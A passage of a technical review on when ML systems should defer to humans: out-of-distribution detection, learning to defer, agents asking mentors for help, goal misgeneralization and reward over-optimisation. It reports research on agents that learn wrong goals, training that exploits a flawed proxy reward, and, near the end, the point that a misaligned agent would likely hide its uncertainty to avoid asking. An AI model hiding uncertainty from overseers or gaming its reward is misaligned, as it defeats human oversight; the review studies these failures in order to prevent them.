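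Because the method uses a single direction, v, it can miss a rare kind of unknown input if a more common kind pulls v elsewhere. For example, if we add a fourth image with the deviation (0, 2), v barely moves and the new image scores practically zero, even though it lies as far from the average as the two high-scoring images. In a hospital, a large number of scans from a new machine might cause a few tumours to be missed in this way.

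Confident mistakes are also hard to find with τ. In the last layer of a softmax classifier, the gradient for the predicted category is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the confidence. All else equal, an image that the network classifies with 99.8% confidence has a gradient 250 times smaller than one at 50%, so it looks ordinary even if the classification is wrong.

Bai and colleagues compare three ways of using the score τ to choose which images humans label. Top-k selection picks the k images with the highest τ. Near-boundary selection finds the value of τ that 95% of familiar images stay below, and picks the k images closest to it. Mixed selection divides the labeling budget between the two.

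### Training on the answers

For each selected image, the annotator chooses one of the known categories or "none". The system then trains a classifier and a detector together, by minimising

(classifier's error on familiar images and labelled shifted images) + α · (detector's error on familiar images and labelled novel images)

The weight α is 10 in the main experiments, though values from 1 to 10 give similar results. The detector should output a positive number for familiar images and a negative one for novel images. A smooth curve replaces the hard count of errors, as in ASAT.

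The labelled grainy dogs appear only in the classifier's half of this formula, so nothing in it directly trains the detector to accept them. The two main measures in the experiments would not show whether the detector rejects them. Accuracy on shifted images counts the classifier's answer whether or not the detector accepts the image, and FPR95 depends only on familiar and novel images. A system could therefore name every grainy dog correctly, reject all the wool, and still refer every grainy dog to a person.

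Bai and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the classifier's error on shifted inputs. In words, with high probability this error is at most the sum of

- the error of the best classifier of the same type on shifted inputs,
- a term for how much the gradients of the familiar data differ from those of the labelled shifted data,
- the lowest achievable error on familiar inputs, and
- terms for having only a limited number of examples.

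They argue that the gradient term fits well with their selection score. But top-k selection picks images with large deviations, which would tend to make this term larger and the bound weaker. The simplified statement in the main text also adds twice the maximum loss. Since an average loss can't exceed the maximum, the inequality in that form holds for any classifier. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments.

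### What a thousand labels achieved

The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, and the shifted ones were CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise. For the novel categories, Bai and colleagues used five collections in turn, containing house numbers, textures, places and two versions of a set of scenes. An ordinary classifier got 94.8% of the clean images right but only 75.1% of the noisy ones.

The main comparison is with SCONE, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that trains on the same kind of mixture without asking anyone for labels. Averaged over the five collections, 1,000 labels raised accuracy on noisy images from 84.07% to 89.89% and lowered FPR95 from 19.33% to 4.17%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 94%. FPR95 fell by 32 points with textures but by less than one point with one of the scene collections, where SCONE already accepted almost no novel images.

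Most of the improvement over SCONE came from having labels at all, even on randomly chosen images. With textures as the novel images, SCONE had an accuracy of 85.56% and an FPR95 of 37.15%. Labeling 1,000 randomly chosen images gave 89.22% and 9.45%, and the full method gave 90.31% and 4.91%. Labeling random images therefore accounted for about 28 of the 32 points by which FPR95 fell, and more than three quarters of the gain in accuracy. CHILD's results showed a similar pattern. The choice of score still made some difference, and choosing images by the energy score was worse than choosing them at random.

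Even 100 labels helped, giving an accuracy of 86.62% and an FPR95 of 22.16% in the same test. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 2,000 added less than one percentage point of accuracy and lowered FPR95 to 3.60%.

Accuracy also depended on the type of shift. Across 19 artificial changes to the images, it ranged from 82% for frosted-glass blur to 95% for altered brightness. A test on PACS, which has seven categories shown in four styles, is closer to a change of setting that a person would recognise. The method averaged 91.3%, compared with 86.9% for the best competitor, and gained most on cartoons and sketches. But the competing methods had a harder task because they are designed to work without any samples of the new style.

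In each CIFAR-10 run, the novel test images were new pictures from the same collection as the labelled ones. The results show that a detector can learn to reject textures after a person has labelled other textures "none". They provide much less evidence about how it would handle another kind of image the first time one appears.

### Labelling where the detector is least certain

If the strangest images are nearly all of one kind, top-k selection teaches the model mostly about that kind. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) therefore looks for the point where an image is equally likely to belong to a known or a novel category. At that point, the detector's score predicts the category no better than chance, so each human label adds information that the score could not provide.

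Finding this point takes half of the budget. Imagine the images in a row, from the most familiar score to the strangest. The system picks random images from the row, a person labels them, and the system keeps a running count that goes up by one for each known category and down by one for each "none". Suppose the answers for ten images, in order of score, are

known, known, none, known, known, none, none, known, none, none

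The count peaks at 3 after the fifth image, so the system estimates that the crossing point is there. As labels come in, the system narrows the part of the row it draws images from. It then uses the other half of the budget on the images nearest the estimate, with equal numbers on each side. Training uses the same joint objective as before.

The table compares the selection rules in the two papers, with textures as the novel images in both. The counts show how many familiar, shifted and novel images each rule selected.

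| Test | Selection rule | Familiar / shifted / novel | Accuracy on shifted images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: 100 labels, 10% novel | Top-k | 0 / 57 / 43 | 86.6% | 22.2% |
| | Near-boundary | 44 / 50 / 6 | 85.1% | 41.7% |
| | Mixed | 25 / 51 / 24 | 85.4% | 36.2% |
| AHA: 500 labels, 30% novel | Top-k | 0 / 87 / 413 | 85.4% | 8.5% |
| | Near-boundary | 67 / 263 / 170 | 87.6% | 9.5% |
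| | AHA | 17 / 219 / 264 | 88.8% | 4.7% |

The papers' results for near-boundary selection seem to conflict. It had the lowest accuracy in the first test but beat top-k by two points in the second. The number of novel images each rule selected may explain the difference. In the first test, where 10% of the images were novel, near-boundary selection found only six of them, too few to train a detector. In the second, where 30% were novel, top-k used over four fifths of its labels on novel images, which left few for the classifier. The tests also differ in labeling budget and in the score used to rank the images, so the comparison is not clean, but in each test the best rule found a good number of both novel and familiar images.

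This would also explain why AHA's advantage varies. With 30% novel images, its accuracy was 5.3 points higher than top-k's at 100 labels but only 0.6 points higher at 2,000, when even a lopsided selection contains plenty of both kinds. In the standard mixture with 10% novel images and 1,000 labels, AHA averaged 90.00% accuracy and an FPR95 of 3.54% over the five collections, barely better than the earlier method's 89.89% and 4.17%. With textures its FPR95 was slightly worse. (Bai, Zhang and Nowak report an accuracy gain of 5.05 points over SCONE, but the five SCONE values in their own table average 84.07%, not the printed 84.95%, so the gain is closer to 5.9.)

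A larger test used 100 categories from ImageNet, a big photograph collection, as the familiar data and plant photographs as the novel data. AHA's accuracy on shifted images was 72.7%, compared with 65.3% for SCONE, and its FPR95 was 2.6%, compared with SCONE's 27.1%. AHA's accuracy on familiar images was 1.6 points lower than SCONE's, so the extra training may have slightly reduced it.

### From "none of these" to a new category

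In both methods, every novel image gets the same label. A hospital that keeps receiving tumour scans would eventually want its system to recognise them. Open-world learning studies how a system can group the inputs it has rejected and extend its classifier to cover them. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) include two safeguards. The system waits until it has stored enough rejected inputs, and it checks the quality of each group before adding it as a new category. It can return a poor group to the store or discard it. The check matters because the store also contains familiar inputs that the detector rejected by mistake. In experiments with ImageNet images, systems that managed their rejected inputs this way did significantly better than simple combinations of standard parts.

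Grouping similar scans could save a lot of human work, because a radiologist could name a whole group after reading a few scans from it. But similarity alone does not determine the right groups. Zhu and colleagues give the example of red flowers, yellow flowers and red cars, which a system could sort by colour or by kind. Labelled examples of the known categories help the system learn which differences matter. Without learning this, a system could group tumour scans by the machine that took them. If a radiologist then named a mixed group after reading a few of its scans, one wrong name would mislabel many scans.

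The number of new categories is usually unknown as well. One way to estimate it is to mix labelled and unlabelled examples, try several numbers of groups, and keep the number that best recovers the known categories. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a new category is harder to reject when it closely resembles a known one. Once rejected, however, it is easier to group, because more of what the system learned about known categories applies to it. If the resemblance is weak, this knowledge can even make the grouping worse.

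Teaching a classifier a new category can make it worse at recognising the old ones. If a hospital has deleted its original scans for privacy reasons and trains its classifier only on new tumour scans, accuracy on healthy and Alzheimer's scans may collapse. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Zhu and colleagues trace it to three changes in the network. The internal features shift, so the weights for the old categories no longer fit them. The features of the old and new categories also start to overlap. Finally, because all the training examples come from the new category, the boundary moves in its favour and the classifier labels too many scans as tumours.

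A designer can reduce forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for old categories, or changes in the network's answers. The designer can also keep a small set of old examples and mix them into the new training data. Where privacy rules out keeping images, the system can store or generate internal features instead. With a large pre-trained network, the designer can leave its weights fixed and train only a small set of additional inputs, called prompts. The two methods that label only known categories and "none" largely avoid the problem by training on the full set of familiar images again, which a hospital can do only if it still has them.

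### What a category label leaves out

Both papers took their labels from the benchmarks, so every answer was correct. The "noisy binary search" in AHA also assumes that the annotator makes no mistakes. The noise comes from the overlap between the scores of known and novel images. If the annotator mistook 20% of novel images for a known category, the search would settle where 62.5% of the images are novel, instead of 50%.

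The effect on training could be more serious, because a wrong label teaches the model the opposite of what it should learn. When a radiologist labels a tumour scan "healthy", the detector loses an example of what to reject, and the classifier learns that "healthy" includes scans like this one. In the test with 100 labels, top-k selection picked 43 novel images and 57 shifted ones. With the same 20% error rate, about 9 of the 66 images labelled with a known category would be wrong. Bai, Zhang and Nowak warn that biased or poor labels could make a model worse, and recommend vetting crowdsourced labels carefully.

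Some inputs do not fit the labelling form even when the annotator is right. A patient can have both Alzheimer's disease and a tumour, in which case the label "Alzheimer's" is correct but dangerously incomplete. A radiologist who thinks a blurred scan is probably healthy has to answer "healthy" or "none", and neither records her doubt. A tumour calls for a specialist, a scan of a knee for a corrected record and a corrupted file for a repeat scan, but all three are labelled "none". FPR95 also counts wrongly accepting any of them as the same mistake.

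Splitting "none" into better categories would help, but a category only identifies an input, not how to respond to it. In Zhu and colleagues' driving example, a car meets something it can't classify, perhaps a deer or a hole in the road, and stops or slows down, a response its designers chose in advance. If a person later labels the object "deer", the car can recognise the next deer, but it can't learn from the label whether to brake hard with a lorry close behind. To teach it that, a person would have to demonstrate the manoeuvre, compare two possible ones, or take the wheel.

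## When should a person take the decision, and what if that person errs?

Handing control of a car to a person helps only if the person would drive better than the car. The detectors described so far don't account for how well the person would do. For example, they refer a scan to a radiologist because it looks unfamiliar, regardless of how likely the radiologist is to read it correctly.

A field called learning to defer trains systems on the comparison itself. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag worked out a practical way to train it in 2020. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version before extending it. The system consists of a classifier h and a rejector r. If r(x) = 1, the expert decides on input x, and if r(x) = 0, the classifier does. With y for the correct label and m for the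 expert's answer, training aims to minimise

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

where 1{…} equals one if the statement in the braces is true and zero otherwise. This is the error rate of the pair, which counts the classifier's mistakes on the inputs it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the inputs it refers. Only one of the two terms applies to any input, so the loss is lowest if the system always picks whichever of the two is less likely to be wrong:

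refer x if P(m = y | x) ≥ max_c P(y = c | x)

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on x. The right side is the chance that the most probable category is correct, which is the best a classifier can do from x alone. An expert can do better than this by knowing something that isn't in the image, such as the patient's history.

The table applies this rule to four brain scans, with invented figures.

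| Scan | Looks unfamiliar | Classifier right | Radiologist right | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint early Alzheimer's, usual machine | No | 60% | 80% | Refer |
| Healthy brain, new machine | Yes | 90% | 85% | Keep |
| Tumour | Yes | 0% | 95% | Refer |
| Disease that nobody has described | Yes | 0% | 5% | Refer |

A detector would wrongly let the faint Alzheimer's scan through and wrongly stop the healthy one from the new machine. The undescribed disease is new to both the classifier and the radiologist. The rule still refers that scan to the radiologist, because her 5% chance of being right is higher than the classifier's 0%. But her answer will probably be wrong, and a system that learns from her will record it as correct. The patient needs a further test, and the loss has no term for that option.

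The loss also does not account for the expert's time. If a radiologist were one percentage point more accurate than the classifier on every scan, the rule would send her all of them. A designer can add a penalty c for each referral, so that the system refers a scan only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by at least c.

### Learning whom to trust

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn them from examples that both the expert and a reliable source have labelled. It gets one extra output, "refer", next to its ordinary categories, and softmax turns all the outputs into probabilities. For a single example, the loss of Mozannar and Sontag is

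−log p_y(x) − 1{m = y} · log p_refer(x)

The first term raises the output for the correct category. The second raises the output for "refer", but only if the expert got this example right. Suppose that 70% of scans with a certain appearance are healthy, 30% show Alzheimer's, and the expert is right on 80% of them. The loss is lowest when the outputs for "healthy", "Alzheimer's" and "refer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80, or 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. The system refers these scans because "refer" has the largest output. If the expert's accuracy were below 70%, the system would classify them itself.

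This training relies on the expert's answers to familiar scans. "Refer" is an output of a network that can be confident and wrong, and nothing in the training makes that output more likely on an unfamiliar scan, such as one showing a tumour. Learning to defer helps a system decide whom to trust on inputs like those it has seen, but it can't replace a detector for unfamiliar ones.

### An expert who gets tired

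The expert's accuracy may also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, was 82.74% early in the morning and 71.70% late in the morning.

Suppose that a classifier is right on 77% of healthy cases at any hour, and that 1,000 healthy cases arrive, half of them early and half late. The radiologists alone would raise 228 false alarms and the classifier alone 230. Their average specificity is 77.2%, slightly above the classifier's, so a rule that ignores the time would refer every case. A rule that refers the early cases and keeps the late ones would produce 86 false alarms from the radiologists and 115 from the classifier, or 201 in total. (A real rule would also have to count missed cancers. Radiologists who call more healthy cases suspicious late in the morning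 may be catching more tumours as well.)

Mou and colleagues add the time t to the expert's side of the rule:

refer x at time t if P_t(m = y | x) ≥ max_c P(y = c | x)

The classifier's performance stays the same, on the assumption that the task doesn't change. Tracking time helps only if the expert is more accurate than the classifier at some times and less accurate at others. If the expert's specificity fell from 95% to 84% over the morning, referring cases to the expert would be the better choice throughout.

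They built two versions. One has a separate "refer" output for every time step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next. At each step, this network receives the current input's features and an indicator of whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

All the tests used simulated experts. In the main test, the system classified sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the expert's accuracy at each step followed that of one of three real people from an earlier labelling study. The first was nearly perfect initially and then deteriorated sharply, the second had a brief lapse, and the third declined more mildly in the second half. The table gives the accuracy of system and expert together.

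| Person and type of drift | Ignores time | Output for each step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no record of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454, sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004, brief lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54, mild decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's actual answers, the recurrent network scored 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than the system that ignores time. With 200 answers per person, the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. Mou and colleagues had also picked people with pronounced drift, whereas only 18 of the 2,571 people in the labelling study lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second half of their session.

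For a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents. The residents' drafts matched the final reports less and less over the working day, with some recovery around lunch. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to accuracies between 69.5% and 88.5%, based on the performance of three radiologists on the same X-ray collection. This drift was too small to change the decision to refer, so they exaggerated it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With this expert, the average AUROC (the chance that an X-ray with a given finding scores higher than one without it) rose from 0.792 to 0.836. The method can evidently follow a strong drift, but a hospital whose radiologists tire at a more ordinary rate might gain little from it.

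A third test, on abusive tweets, used three made-up curves for fatigue and practice. The recurrent network gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

Most of the benefit came from the time pattern that the network learned in training. Hiding the expert's record reduced the benefit by at most 0.4 points (last column of the table), because the network had already learned at which steps this expert tended to fail. The record was more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern. When the expert's accuracy suddenly dropped by 15 points, the record added 0.6 points for person 454 and less for the other two. Such departures can also make the method harmful. Mou and colleagues made the sequences ten steps longer than in training and lowered the expert's accuracy by ten points in the added steps. For person 54, the recurrent network then did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignores time.

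The system can measure the expert's accuracy only on cases it has referred, and only if someone later checks the answers. If it stops referring cases at eleven because the radiologist is tired, it gets no new answers from her and may go on keeping every case after she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest still referring a few cases, which resembles the audit labels used in threshold control but checks the person instead of the detector. They also warn that a system that takes over from a tired expert reduces human oversight when its own mistakes would matter more, so the expert should be able to overrule it.

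In these simulations, the expert's chance of error depended on the time, not the input. The results therefore provide no evidence about unknown inputs, which may be as unfamiliar to an expert as to the classifier.

### When an error can't be undone

Learning to defer treats each case separately, and a wrong reading of one scan doesn't affect the next. But a self-driving car's decisions are connected. One wrong turn can put the car on a flooded road, and driving well afterwards doesn't undo the damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) examines how an agent, a system that acts step by step, could learn when some mistakes can't be undone.

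Learning by trial and error can't work when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to no reward forever, with no way back from either. If it learns only from its own attempts, it can't tell which door is which until it has gone through one. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and they get around it by giving the agent a mentor.

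1. The agent observes its situation, which is a list of n numbers.
2. It decides whether to ask. If it does, the mentor demonstrates the action that he or she would take in this situation.
3. The agent acts, and its action influences which situation comes next.

The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and never observes a reward, so everything it learns comes from the demonstrations. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own when each starts from the same situation and acts separately for T steps. If the agent picks the wrong door at the first step, its regret includes the reward it loses as a result at every later step. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the two only from wherever the agent has ended up, so they don't count the loss from having chosen the wrong door.

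Asking at every step would be safe, but then the agent would never become independent. It has to reuse advice, and for this Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding an irreparable error when taking action a in situation s, π(s) is the mentor's action in s, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. If L is 2 and two situations are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding an irreparable error by at most two percentage points. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the situations would have to be described by numbers chosen so that the two spots were far apart.

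The algorithm combines stored advice with an ordinary learning method.

1. The learning method, trained on earlier answers from the mentor, proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored advice for the most similar situation in which the mentor took this same action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor's action and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
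5. At random steps the agent asks regardless, and the answers improve the learning method.

The search covers only situations in which the mentor took the action the agent now intends to take. A car may therefore ask the mentor for help on a familiar bend, because it is about to overtake there and the mentor never has.

When the agent acts alone, the mentor has already chosen the same action on an input at most ε away, so the agent's chance of avoiding disaster is at most L · ε below the mentor's. The agent's chance is lower only at steps where its proposal differs from what the mentor would do, and the learning method limits the expected number of these mistakes, R. The expected shortfall in safety over the whole run is therefore at most L · ε · R. Long runs need a smaller ε because small risks accumulate. For example, a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster at each step gives only a 37% chance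 of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

### How many questions the guarantee takes

Plaut and colleagues set ε and the number of random questions according to the length of the run. They then prove that the regret and the expected number of questions both grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and a logarithm. The exponent is below one, so the regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero in long runs. The agent ends up performing about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. Earlier guarantees of this kind required errors to be reversible, some prior knowledge of what is safe, or a finite number of possible situations.

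The exponent is close to one unless n is small. Ignoring the constants, the bound for a run of a million steps allows the agent to ask questions at about 3% of steps if a single number describes the situation, at 53% with ten numbers, and at 93% with a hundred. With ten numbers, halving the permitted rate requires a run four million times as long. The agent needs this many questions because it has to collect advice all over an n-dimensional space. A camera image alone contains many thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect a set of demonstrations collected beforehand could reduce the number of questions considerably.

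The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. A learnable family of policies makes it possible to avoid both. The agent must also observe everything relevant about its situation and measure distances between situations perfectly, which is similar to having a perfect detector for unknown inputs.

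The theorem assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation. A radiologist who reads a scan correctly at eight o'clock and misreads it at eleven breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the tired experts whom Mou and colleagues simulate.

The theorem does not require a good mentor. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor sometimes drives into floods, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do little worse. Plaut and colleagues mention an older result by Kosoy, which shows that an agent with an imperfect mentor can still approach the best possible reward, provided that the mentor never takes an unsafe action and has some chance of taking the best one. That result also requires a finite number of situations.

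### A coin in the wrong place

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent can detect when it needs help. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin and avoid monsters. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran on to the right-hand wall. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

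Trinh and colleagues then let the agent ask a mentor, a second agent trained on the changed levels, for its next action. At first the agent asked when its choice of action was uncertain, for example when even its most probable action had a low probability. They tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and with each one the agent got the coin more often than without help. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

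Trinh and colleagues next added an anomaly detector that had learned what the training levels look like. It did slightly better than the uncertainty measures on the raw image, and clearly better on the agent's internal features. Yet an agent that asked the mentor with a fixed probability at every step beat all the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the detector. The researchers suspect that asking at random works because it brings in the mentor early, before the agent goes wrong.

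To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two asking policies directly on the changed levels, which a designer could rarely do in practice. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The policy that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's internal features. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the mentor could show it whether and how far to jump.

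Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin, in which case no detector that uses those features could react to it. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from a policy's behavior and not from examining the features. The policy that asked near ledges is also consistent with learning to defer. It had learned where the mentor's help was worth having, so it could ask at useful moments without detecting what had changed, but it needed the changed levels to learn this.

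In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports on a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. The two best methods were simple. One asked when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and the other decided at random at each step whether to ask. More sophisticated detectors did no better than a baseline that handed a random selection of whole levels to the mentor. With random asking, the agent is more likely to hand over control the longer a level lasts, so it tends to ask on levels where it is stuck. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, most of the help would come too late.

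*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests more broadly than a single video game, comparing 23 methods in 19 environments that include grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent can hand control to an expert and take it back. Each step under the expert's control reduces the reward by a share α of the average reward per step, so at α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert ends up with a reward of about zero. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained directly on the test conditions.

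The agent in this benchmark does not encounter the expert or the new tasks before the test, so the designer has to choose an asking policy without seeing it in use. Danesh and colleagues choose one by simulating the test on the training tasks, with the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained version as the agent that needs help. They found that this simulation works well for selecting policies, and they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the policies. However, to make the simulation realistic, a designer must already know roughly how badly the agent will perform on the new tasks.

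### Whom the agent copies

When errors can't be repaired, even a fairly good detector may not be enough. Suppose a detector misses 5% of unfamiliar situations, the limit in the hospital examples, and the agent causes a disaster one time in ten when it acts alone in a situation the detector missed. The agent then has a 61% chance of avoiding disaster over 100 unfamiliar situations, and less than a 1% chance over 1,000.

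An agent can also be too ready to copy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit a set of places in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after it left. In the test, the agent also followed a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order. Its past rewards, which it received as an input, could have exposed the bad partner, but training had rewarded following because the partner had always been right. The paper presents the case as one that nobody set up on purpose.

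The mentors in CoinRun had trained on the changed levels, so they were competent in situations unfamiliar to the agent. The experts that Danesh and colleagues describe are likewise trained for the test tasks. But a person called to a strange situation may never have seen it. In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, a single wrong answer can do lasting harm, because the agent stores the mentor's action and can repeat it in every situation within ε without asking again. The algorithm has no step for removing bad advice. A designer could have a second person check a random sample of the stored answers, much as a panel could reread scans in threshold control.

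If neither the agent nor the mentor knows what to do, a cautious default may be better than either one's best guess. Plaut describes a method, developed with Liaw, for an agent that has no mentor but can always fall back on a safe policy, such as doing nothing. The agent tries its own policy in situations close to familiar ones and widens this region for longer runs. In long runs, its average performance approaches the best possible if rewards change gradually with distance and situations arrive independently of one another. The method needs a safe fallback, and stopping may not be safe for a car with a lorry close behind.

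Language models that carry out tasks with software tools can often stop safely. In another experiment that Plaut reports, Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 such models to quit whenever they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Over 144 simulated tasks, the average safety rating rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the helpfulness rating fell by only 0.03. Another language model gave the ratings. The experiment didn't test a general instruction to be careful without the option to quit, so the improvement may have come from the warning rather than the option.

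All these schemes need an agent that asks, or stops, when it should. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He therefore wants developers to make asking part of an agent's training, rather than a check they add afterwards. An agent designed to be unsure of its objective would have a reason to ask, because it could learn more about the objective from the answer. The CoinRun agent was not designed this way, and it had already learned to aim for the wall before the coin moved.

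## Does feedback on familiar cases carry over to unfamiliar ones?

Unlike an agent with a mentor, a chat assistant usually has nobody to ask for help when it meets something new. Developers collect most of the feedback on it before release. Its answer to a later, unusual request depends on how that feedback generalises, meaning how training on some cases changes the model's behaviour on others.

The reward model may generalise badly. Suppose it learned from comparisons of English summaries and now has to score French ones. If it scores worse French summaries above better ones, training will push the assistant towards writing the worse ones, even though no rater preferred them.

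The trained system can also learn the wrong goal from rewards that are all correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find keys in a maze and open chests with them. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, it had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization.

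The two failures need different remedies. Comparisons of French summaries would improve the reward model. The maze agent already had a correct reward, so it needed practice in mazes with spare keys.

### How well reward models judge unfamiliar answers

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model for summaries. They translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked how often the model still picked the better of two summaries. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

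| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so translating only the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. Translating only the texts removed much less.

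In a second test, LeVine and colleagues changed words at random. The model's confidence fell along with its accuracy when they changed many words, but when they changed only a few, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident about slightly unfamiliar answers. An assistant changes gradually during training, so the first unfamiliar answers it produces would probably be of this kind.

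Later studies found that how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar cases depends on the kind of change and the kind of model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares explicit reward models, which output a score, with implicit ones, which derive a score from the probabilities a language model gives to an answer. On maths data, both were about 97% accurate on familiar cases. When the wording shifted, the explicit model was still 91.8% accurate, while the implicit one fell to 51.5%. When the subject changed, both were close to guessing, at 56.3% and 51.7%.

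*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a similar split for a model that scores the recorded runs of AI agents. On runs from an unseen agent model, its AUROC rose from 0.795 after training on one other model's runs to 0.835 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 on familiar runs. But on unseen benchmarks, it did no better than an untrained version, however many benchmarks it had trained on.

Reward models are not always less accurate on unfamiliar data. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that its reward model for generated videos, when judging physical errors and distortions, was 80.1% accurate on data from outside its training collection and 78.5% on data from inside it. The outside videos may have been easier to judge.

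### Training against a flawed score

A reward model that is right 70% of the time on random pairs can still do harm in training, because training favours whatever answers it scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy's score kept rising, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

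One way to optimise is best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Another is reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that would make the chosen answer worse on average. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

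Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise of equal variance, an answer that the proxy rates 2 points above average is on average 1 point better by the gold score, so choosing answers by the proxy still raises the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must follow some other pattern. One plausible pattern is that they grow as answers become less like those in the comparisons.

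The KL penalty in RLHF is supposed to limit such damage. In these experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not produce a better model at any given distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

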